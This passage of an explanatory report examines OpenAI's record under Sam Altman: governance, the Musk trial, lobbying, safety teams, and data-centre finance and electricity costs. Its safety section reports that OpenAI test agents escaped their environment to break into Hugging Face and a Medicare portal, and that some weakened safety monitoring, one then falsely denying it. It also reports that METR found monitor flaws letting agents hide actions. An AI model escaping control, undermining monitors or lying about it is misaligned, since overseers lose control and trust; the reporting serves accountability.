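The *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, came closer to a public account. It drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Its main charge is that OpenAI gave up its safety commitments one after another as it grew. Insiders told the reporters that the charter no longer guides the company. According to Tech Brew, Altman's allies now fill the board. The investigation also covers possible fraud and Altman's dealings in the Gulf, which *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses at more length.

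Altman told the reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". He answered the charge of dishonesty mainly by admitting that he avoids conflict. Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* notes that his supporters cite OpenAI's rapid progress as a sign of good leadership, and that the investigation reaches no definitive conclusion.

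OpenAI's progress is a poor answer to a charge about accountability, because an executive can be very successful and still be impossible to remove. A better defence is that the old board handled Altman's dismissal badly. It asked hundreds of employees to accept losing their leader without telling them why. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed. The board might have succeeded in removing him if it had offered a clear explanation and a successor the staff trusted.

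Even so, the board's power to dismiss Altman, which he had recommended as a safeguard in June 2023, did not work when the board used it that November. The Foundation's directors still have that legal power, and the new board included D'Angelo, who had not been Altman's supporter. But any director who considers using the power now knows that Toner and McCauley lost their board seats after they used it.

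### What the Musk trial settled

Elon Musk sued Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for a particular public purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and started selling the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

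The entry looks bad for Brockman, but it is mainly about fairness to Musk and doesn't show that a for-profit company would betray the public. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla, his car company. Altman told the jury that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

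One email from the case bears more directly on the mission. OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". On October 1, 2022, Altman emailed the board to propose that OpenAI release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. In the copy that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, Altman wants to act soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, a rival that gave its models away. He adds that the release would help to discourage others from releasing similar models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

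A reader could defend this on safety grounds. OpenAI's charter warns against a race to build AGI, and a race with fewer well-funded entrants might be safer. But Altman does not give that reason in the passage Willison quotes, and keeping money from competitors is an ordinary commercial tactic. The email therefore supports the charge that OpenAI sometimes used a public good, in this case free software, for private advantage. Having mixed motives is a fairly mild offence here, though, because the public would still have received useful software.

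OpenAI did not release a language model of that kind soon afterwards. In January 2025 Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights, and added that not everyone there agreed. OpenAI released its two downloadable models that August.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never weighed this evidence. He had filed in August 2024, and the law gave him three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so the dispute was about what he knew before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez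 Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped in the breach.

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the outcome "not a technical decision" but "a substantive one". He is partly right. The judge had twice declined to settle the timing herself because it depended on disputed facts, and the jury preferred OpenAI's version. That gives some support to the company's claim that Musk had long known about its commercial plans. But a charity can mistreat the public with a donor's full knowledge, so what Musk knew doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose.

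Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The appeal will be hard to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one. There appeared to be no ruling on the appeal by early December. If Musk won, he would probably get another chance to argue his case, and a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

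State attorneys general, who oversee charities, have had more influence on OpenAI's structure than Musk. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. That October, they allowed the reorganisation on conditions. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. These conditions are the strongest legal ties between the mission and the company, but OpenAI accepted them from officials who could have sued to block the reorganisation.

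### From licensing to lighter rules

Altman first testified in the US Senate on May 16, 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Several senators praised him for requesting so much regulation, which companies rarely do.

Two years later, at the Senate hearing of May 2025, Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to adopt European-style rules requiring companies to get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework instead of different rules in each state. Supporters can partly reconcile the two answers, since licensing a few extremely powerful systems is much narrower than requiring prior approval for AI in general. But Altman no longer volunteered the idea of licensing, and his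 emphasis had clearly moved from restraint to speed.

OpenAI had always been less enthusiastic about regulation in its lobbying than Altman was in his first testimony. In June 2023, a month after that testimony, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In a paper it sent them in 2022, the company had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Lawmakers later adopted some of the wording OpenAI suggested.

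In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the makers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and could have made them liable for catastrophic harm. It argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Two former employees replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws, although Congress had passed no federal law to replace them.

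OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but was still small beside Meta's, which exceeded $24 million that year. Brockman gave $50 million to Leading the Future, but it was his own money, so it is weaker evidence about the company's policy.

OpenAI faced more embarrassment in October 2025, when Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from the company. It demanded his private messages about SB 53, another California safety bill. OpenAI replied that Encode had intervened in the Musk case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out whether Musk was behind the opposition, but messages to lawmakers about a safety bill had little to do with that.

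SB 53, which became law, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that it was complying and that the framework's wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). If the wording was ambiguous, the accusation may fail. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and a company has a lot of freedom if it can decide what its own ambiguous rules mean after a release.

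Circumstances changed between Altman's two appearances in the Senate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best and let anyone download it. An American licensing requirement could not have stopped that release. Donald Trump's new administration was also hostile to AI regulation, so a call for licensing had little chance of succeeding. A sincere person could conclude that rules binding only American companies would now do more harm than good.

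But models had also become much more capable, which by Altman's own reasoning in 2023 increased the need for licences. The threat from foreign competitors was already a known concern in 2023, when he proposed an international authority for superintelligence. Events in 2025 also cannot explain why OpenAI was asking Europe for weaker rules in 2022.

OpenAI's interests explain the timing better. In 2023 the company had a clear lead, and a licence might have kept newcomers out. By 2025 it had strong competitors and released new models every few months, so waiting for approval would have been expensive. But self-interest could explain either position, so a critic who calls Altman self-serving both for requesting licences and for opposing them has to say what he could have done to look sincere.

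Altman could have supported SB 1047, an inconvenient bill that had a real chance of passing. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Altman moved back towards supporting regulation in 2026, proposing audits, common rules between countries and an international body that could slow AI down. He made most of these proposals after OpenAI's models had become more dangerous, which suggests that he responds to evidence. He told *Politico* in October that he opposed licences for models a generation or two behind the best, which is compatible with his position in 2023, when he wanted licences only above a high threshold.

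### Safety promises and safety failures

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged to give the team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The *New Yorker* reported that the team received only 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Leike resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) described several prominent insiders who had quit that spring and accused OpenAI of abandoning its principles.

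The wording of the pledge explains part of the gap. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power in mid-2023 would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If capacity was tripling every year, it would have grown about 2.5-fold in the ten months before the team closed, so the promised share would have fallen to

20 percent ÷ 2.5 = 8 percent.

The reported figure is still several times lower. OpenAI might have meant to provide most of the computing power later in the four years, but it closed the team before then.

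In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded a team that studied whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, and in February 2026 it disbanded one that promoted the mission inside the company. Both times, OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere. A large company can reasonably spread safety researchers among the people who build its models, where they may have more influence. But a researcher who reports to the head of a product has less freedom to delay it.

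When the *New Yorker* asked to speak to people working on existential safety, or preventing human extinction, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." This was wrong about the company's research, which included work on monitoring models' reasoning and keeping them honest, both central to controlling powerful AI. The remark is better evidence of how far the old vocabulary had fallen out of use at OpenAI.

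OpenAI's safety work failed to stop agents it was testing (models that act on their own over many steps) from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a security problem in early July didn't understand how serious it was. They rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had broken out again and reached Hugging Face.

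OpenAI already had software that could have caught the agents. It checks a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works, for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI had not switched it on for these tests. The company later calculated that a newer version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a separate experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left those out of the tests as well, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

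This is better evidence of haste than of bad faith. OpenAI cared enough about safety to build the monitoring software, but did not use it on its most dangerous tests, as a company that put safety first probably would have. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes, and of the 19 unauthorised actions by models that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during cyber testing, most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved an OpenAI model.

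OpenAI was fairly quick to admit its agents' role in the break-in. On July 20 it linked them to the attack, and the next day Altman announced "a significant security incident", according to Fatimah (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. In August it let the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish their own report on the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI limited them mainly to one week of activity, and they could not run the model chiefly responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company still had not disclosed everything.

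OpenAI was slower in another case. In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Fortune* reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two newer cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI publicly admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, though it could easily have left this out.

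On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week test of the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July. Its researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. They also found a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around safety restrictions and do anything the person running them could do. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in its working systems, though METR had not checked those repairs.

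METR also reported that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI had written in August that it was already monitoring many of its largest runs before the break-in. The two accounts may refer to different systems, but until OpenAI explains the difference, there is reason for caution about the company's descriptions of its own safeguards.

In November OpenAI went further and agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish what they find, but OpenAI has agreed the scope of each group's work, can remove confidential information from their reports and can ask them to delay publication. Giving up some secrecy is a real concession, though no law obliges OpenAI to renew the arrangement after an embarrassing report.

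### Choices that cost OpenAI something

The slowdown of August 2026 is the clearest candidate for a choice OpenAI made against its commercial interests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

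Altman said at the time that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum" (eWeek, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI did not publish the cost of the slowdown. At about $10.5 billion a year for a 1 GW data centre, including electricity, two idle weeks would cost roughly $400 million per gigawatt. The actual computing cost was probably much lower, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and customer products continued. Losing time to competitors may have mattered more.

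The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards is an ongoing expense. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which the company's stronger models use tools, and it takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks. Staff are supposed to stop the work if an alert suggests a serious breach and they cannot rule one out within 30 minutes.

OpenAI is also rewriting its main safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could be stricter, but it could also relax rules just as they become expensive to follow.

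The table sets these choices beside others from OpenAI's history. The last column gives the explanation that someone on the opposite side would offer.

| Choice | Effect on OpenAI | Did the mission prevail? | The opposing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing training, August 2026 | Lost time | Apparently | It feared lawsuits and new laws |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales | Apparently | A failure after release would have cost more |
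| Monitoring its own agents | Higher running costs | Apparently | It also protects OpenAI's systems |
| Keeping the nonprofit in control, 2025 | Less freedom for investors | Apparently | State officials could have sued |
| Giving Superalignment little computing power | More chips for other work | Apparently not | Chips were scarce everywhere |
| Testing dangerous models without monitoring | Saved time and computing power | Apparently not | Nobody foresaw the break-in |
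| Removing the profit caps | SoftBank's full investment | Apparently not | The mission needed the money |

OpenAI's choices in favour of its mission are recent, and most followed either the break-in or pressure from officials. The company may have learned from a frightening summer, as a responsible company should. It may also have calculated that another accident would bring harsh laws and ruin its share listing. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to explain as such a calculation, because the model failed an internal test and had harmed nobody. However, the public has little evidence about that decision beyond Altman's own account.

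The slowdown delayed the Astra models only briefly. OpenAI had released several by November, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra among the two best models available. This is consistent with OpenAI pausing to fix a problem and then continuing. But because OpenAI remained among the leading developers, the pause shows only that it would accept a modest loss.

The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing and help a careful rival would require a much larger sacrifice. Amodei had pushed for this clause and made it his main safety demand when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. According to Tech Brew's account of his notes, he found as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival. Microsoft had an understandable reason to want the veto, since it was paying for technology that OpenAI might otherwise give away. But the veto meant that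 OpenAI could not be sure of keeping its promise, even if Altman wanted to.

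## Who pays for the build-out and who bears its risks

OpenAI owns very little of the computing power it uses. Other companies borrow money, buy chips and build the data centres, which OpenAI promises to rent for years. Most of those involved should do well if demand for AI is as high as Altman expects. If it is much lower, OpenAI's investors, its suppliers and their lenders will lose money, and so may electricity customers and taxpayers who never chose to take the risk.

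### From a $7 trillion chip plan to Stargate

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a plan to make far more chips and the electricity to run them. The plan might need as much as $7 trillion, about 13 times what the world spent on chips in 2023. Altman said the next month that he had never claimed to be raising that sum. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, describes a smaller effort to raise billions of dollars in the Middle East and elsewhere. No fund on the larger scale appeared, but in August 2025 Altman said OpenAI itself would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025).

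Altman announced Stargate, a smaller and more concrete plan, at the White House on January 21, 2025, with President Trump, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle, a software company that also rents out data centres. The partners promised to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank would handle the finance and OpenAI the operations. Musk replied that they didn't have the money. They probably didn't have the full sum, but large projects are rarely fully funded when announced.

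The name Stargate now covers several separate projects with different owners. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), counted nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* that OpenAI has since added a Georgia project with a contract for 3.2 GW of power and an agreement for about 8 GW of computing capacity in southern Ohio. Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's computing supply, told *Time*, "If anything, we should have bought a lot more."

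### What OpenAI has promised to pay

OpenAI signed most of its largest contracts in 2025. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz added up seven of them and got $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035, with Broadcom, Oracle and Microsoft accounting for $900 billion. In November 2025, Altman put the total at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI gave investors a more cautious target of about $600 billion by 2030 in February 2026, but a presentation that July put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The later figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, which may explain part of the increase.

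OpenAI can change its plans more easily than it can get out of its contracts. The news site The Information reviewed OpenAI's financial statements and found around $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent data centres and chips. On March 31, 2026, the company had no debt, and it had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in the quarter. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) calls the balance sheet "suspiciously clean". That suspicion goes a little far, because companies generally don't have to record a promise to buy future services on the balance sheet until the supplier delivers them. However, a company can go bankrupt even without debt if it cannot pay its rent.

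*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the research firm PitchBook, uses the same number, $665 billion, for the cash OpenAI will burn by the end of 2030. The July presentation instead projects that OpenAI will spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. The Information's description is more convincing because it comes from the accounts.

OpenAI's revenue is growing very fast, but its losses have grown too.

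| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $21 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $5.7 billion | about $7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion |

Over the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI took in $22.4 billion and lost about $28 billion. The quarterly losses are adjusted figures, which usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives the results for 2025, and Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives those for the two latest quarters.

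The July presentation projects revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, or growth of about 77 percent a year. OpenAI has grown faster than that so far, with revenue rising three and a half times in 2025, from $3.7 billion. But $350 billion is what Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in during 2024, a quarter of a century after Google's founding.

Forecasts of OpenAI's revenue have been wrong in both directions. Rolfes expected about $62 billion in 2028, which already looks low, because by the end of September 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year. But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this rate was $20 billion below what the company had told investors a month earlier.

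OpenAI's rival Anthropic came much closer to breaking even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. The two companies count some sales differently, so their revenues are not quite comparable. Still, Anthropic's results suggest that selling advanced AI can cover most of its costs. OpenAI's particular risk is that it has promised to buy so much capacity before knowing how much it will need.

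### When a supplier invests in its own customer

Some of the money OpenAI spends on chips comes from the companies that sell them. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a portion at a time, as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. Suppose the first portion is $10 billion:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI spends the $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, often by renting them from a data centre company that has bought them.
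3. Nvidia records $10 billion of sales. If the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, it also reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion.
4. Investors see rising sales and may pay more for Nvidia's shares. OpenAI now has more chips and a rich backer, which makes it easier to raise money elsewhere.

Nvidia has its $10 billion back and has spent $2.5 billion making chips, so in effect it has swapped chips for shares. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia loses at least the $2.5 billion, and it loses the full $10 billion if another customer would have bought the chips with its own money, which seems likely when chips are scarce.

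Critics call this circular because Nvidia's own money supplies part of the demand for its products, which makes its sales a weaker guide to what others will pay for AI. The arrangement also makes the companies depend on one another. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle, Oracle would order fewer chips, Nvidia's shares would fall, and Nvidia would have less to invest in OpenAI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, said in October 2025 that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*, he describes a Silicon Valley habit of getting others to have "skin in the game" and says many big companies now have a lot of it in OpenAI.

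Suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and makers of aircraft engines lend to airlines. This is ordinary vendor finance as long as the customer can eventually pay from its own earnings and the supplier can survive if it doesn't. It also helps if the supplier can repossess and resell the goods. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, ignored these limits around 2000. It lent billions of dollars to new telecoms companies with few customers, and took heavy losses when many of them failed.

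Nvidia could survive a loss on OpenAI. It had invested far less than $100 billion in OpenAI by early 2026, when it put $30 billion into the company's funding round, and it sells more than $200 billion of products a year. OpenAI depends more on the arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* reports that Amazon, which rents computing power to OpenAI, pledged another $50 billion in the same round. Together, the two suppliers pledged $80 billion, more than twice the revenue OpenAI expects in 2026. The charge of circularity fits Microsoft less well. Its revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was about double everything it had invested in the company, so at least half of that revenue must have come from OpenAI's customers or other backers.

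The chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI, its customer, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI takes delivery of chips and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. If the price hit the final target of $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI would in effect get a huge discount on its chips, and AMD's other shareholders would pay for it by owning a smaller fraction of the company.

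### Guarantees, tax credits and a public stake

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She used the word "backstop" for a federal guarantee, under which taxpayers would repay the lenders if the borrower could not. Lenders charge less interest on loans with such a guarantee. After an immediate outcry, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had muddied her point.

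Altman replied the next day in a post. He said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. If OpenAI failed, he said, others would carry on the work. He acknowledged that the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a separate matter. He also forecast "hundreds of billion" in annual revenue by 2030 (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*).

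Ten days earlier Lehane had written to the White House to ask for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers, copper and steel. He also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centres, and to set a national target of 100 GW of new power capacity a year. He pointed out that China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW.

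Altman's post is consistent with the letter, because Lehane did not ask for guarantees on data centre loans. But the tax credit could cost the public more than a guarantee would. The credit for chip factories is 35 percent from 2026. If Congress applied it to the full cost of a $50 billion data centre, taxpayers would give up

0.35 × $50 billion = $17.5 billion

even if the project succeeded. Suppose instead that the government guaranteed $50 billion of loans, that the project had a 10 percent chance of failing, and that lenders could recover half their money by selling what was left. The expected cost would be

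0.10 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion.

So OpenAI did want public money for its data centres, though Altman's post could be read as saying it wanted none. Many industries ask for tax credits, and there is a respectable argument that the country gains from having this one at home. Lehane cites an analysis by OpenAI, the company asking for the money, that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to economic growth over three years.

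The government could also end up rescuing OpenAI without having promised to. If enough banks, suppliers and pension funds depended on OpenAI's contracts, officials might decide that letting it fail would do too much damage. Officials would make that decision even if Altman had said beforehand that OpenAI should be allowed to fail.

A public stake would give citizens some of the profit in return for carrying some of this risk. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, and Altman discussed public ownership with Senator Sanders. The government set a precedent in August 2025, when it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, largely by turning promised grants into shares. A tenth of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation would have been worth about $250 for each American. That would not change many lives, though it could grow a great deal if Altman is right about AI. A government that owned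 a tenth of OpenAI would also have a reason to regulate it less strictly.

### How a data centre changes other people's electricity bills

A large new customer can push other people's bills up or down. Power stations and lines cost much the same to own however much electricity flows through them, so the charge for each unit depends on how many customers share the cost. Take a utility with $1 billion of such costs a year and sales of 10 TWh, and suppose that a new data centre wants another 5 TWh. (The figures are invented and leave out fuel.)

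| What happens | Yearly fixed costs | Sales | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10 cents |
| The data centre uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 15 TWh | 6.7 cents |
| The utility builds new plants for it | $1.8 billion | 15 TWh | 12 cents |
| The utility builds the plants, but the data centre never opens | $1.8 billion | 10 TWh | 18 cents |

Other customers are worst off when demand for AI falls short after the utility has built new plants. A contract can protect them by making the data centre pay for the plants whether or not it uses their power.

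Both effects have appeared on American grids. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Existing plants and lines could serve much of that growth. Supply has since tightened in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power stations for promising to be available. That price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and later to more than $330.

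PJM's independent market monitor attributed roughly $23 billion, nearly half the cost of three of these auctions, to data centres. Osmonbekov cites an estimate of the same size. Divided evenly among the people in PJM's region, the $23 billion comes to about $115 each per year for three years, although businesses pay a good part of it. Some of it reflects data centres that utilities only expected, so customers have already begun to pay for demand that may never arrive.

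Those expectations are often too high, because developers ask for connections in several places and build in only one. In August 2026 the main Texas grid had requests for about 474 GW of new connections, more than five times its record peak demand. Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to examine data centres more closely before letting them connect.

### The opposition and Altman's response

Seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, and nearly half strongly oppose one, according to a Gallup poll from May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits* reported that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. By July, local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums.

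"Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," Altman told *Time* in August. In September he told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits and that OpenAI had done badly too. He has some reason to blame communication, since only 8 percent of opponents live near a data centre. But a grid spreads costs over a whole region, so people can pay for a data centre without living near it, and better advertising will not do much for those whose bills have gone up. In a Pew survey, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for household energy costs.

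Voters backed limits on data centres in 46 of 47 measures, counting November's votes and six earlier ones, according to the election website Ballotpedia (EconoTimes, *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits*, 2026). Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, banned data centres above 25 megawatts by 79 percent to 21. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, argues that voters mostly chose limits over outright bans. In Perry, Ohio, for example, 87 percent voted to make large developers who want tax breaks post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. But a 25-megawatt limit in effect bans OpenAI's campuses, which need at least 40 times as much power.

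Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a "National Community Compact", in which it promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment that its campuses need. It also promised to post financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers do not have to pay if it delays or cancels a project. These guarantees are the right protection against the last case in the table. Friar also said that OpenAI would keep funding new data centres (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Hears Voters' Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers*).

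The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, and OpenAI's partners own most of the Stargate sites. The company had made an earlier but less definite promise for every Stargate site in *Stargate Community* (2026), published in January, where it committed to "paying our own way on energy" so that its operations would not raise local prices. In Wisconsin, the developers are to pay for all the new power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Michigan, the project pays for new batteries but draws on the utility's existing power plants.

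Even a company that keeps both promises can raise other people's bills. If OpenAI pays for its own gas plant, it still competes with utilities for turbines and fuel, which raises prices, and the utilities pass the increase on to their customers. It would also compete for labour. Lehane wrote that OpenAI's five-year plans would need about a fifth of the country's existing workers in some skilled trades, including specialised electricians and mechanics. That demand would raise electricians' pay considerably, making them more expensive for everyone else to hire.

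### Altman on energy and water

Altman accepts complaints about AI's energy use as fair but mostly dismisses those about water. At an event in India in February 2026, an interviewer asked him about a figure of 17 gallons of water per ChatGPT query. He called claims that a query uses gallons of water "completely untrue, totally insane", Fortune (2026) reported. His own estimate, from *The Gentle Singularity*, is 0.000085 gallons per query, 200,000 times less. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that comes to about 210,000 gallons a day, roughly what 700 American homes use.

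Altman did not explain how he arrived at his estimate, which may leave out the water that power stations use. But he is right that 17 gallons is absurd, and OpenAI's newer sites have cooling systems that reuse the same water. According to the mayor of Abilene, the data centre there will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Such systems save water but generally need more electricity than evaporative cooling does.

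Altman conceded that AI's total energy consumption is a legitimate concern, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman defends AI’s resource consumption* (2026). He added that people also take a lot of energy to train, because they eat for about twenty years before they become useful. That food contains about 17 megawatt-hours of energy, while outside estimates for training GPT-4 are around 50,000. Training the model therefore took as much energy as feeding some 3,000 people to adulthood, which is modest for something that hundreds of millions of people used. But the comparison does not help much with the policy question, because people will eat whether or not anyone builds a data centre, while AI's electricity use adds to existing demand.

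### If demand falls short

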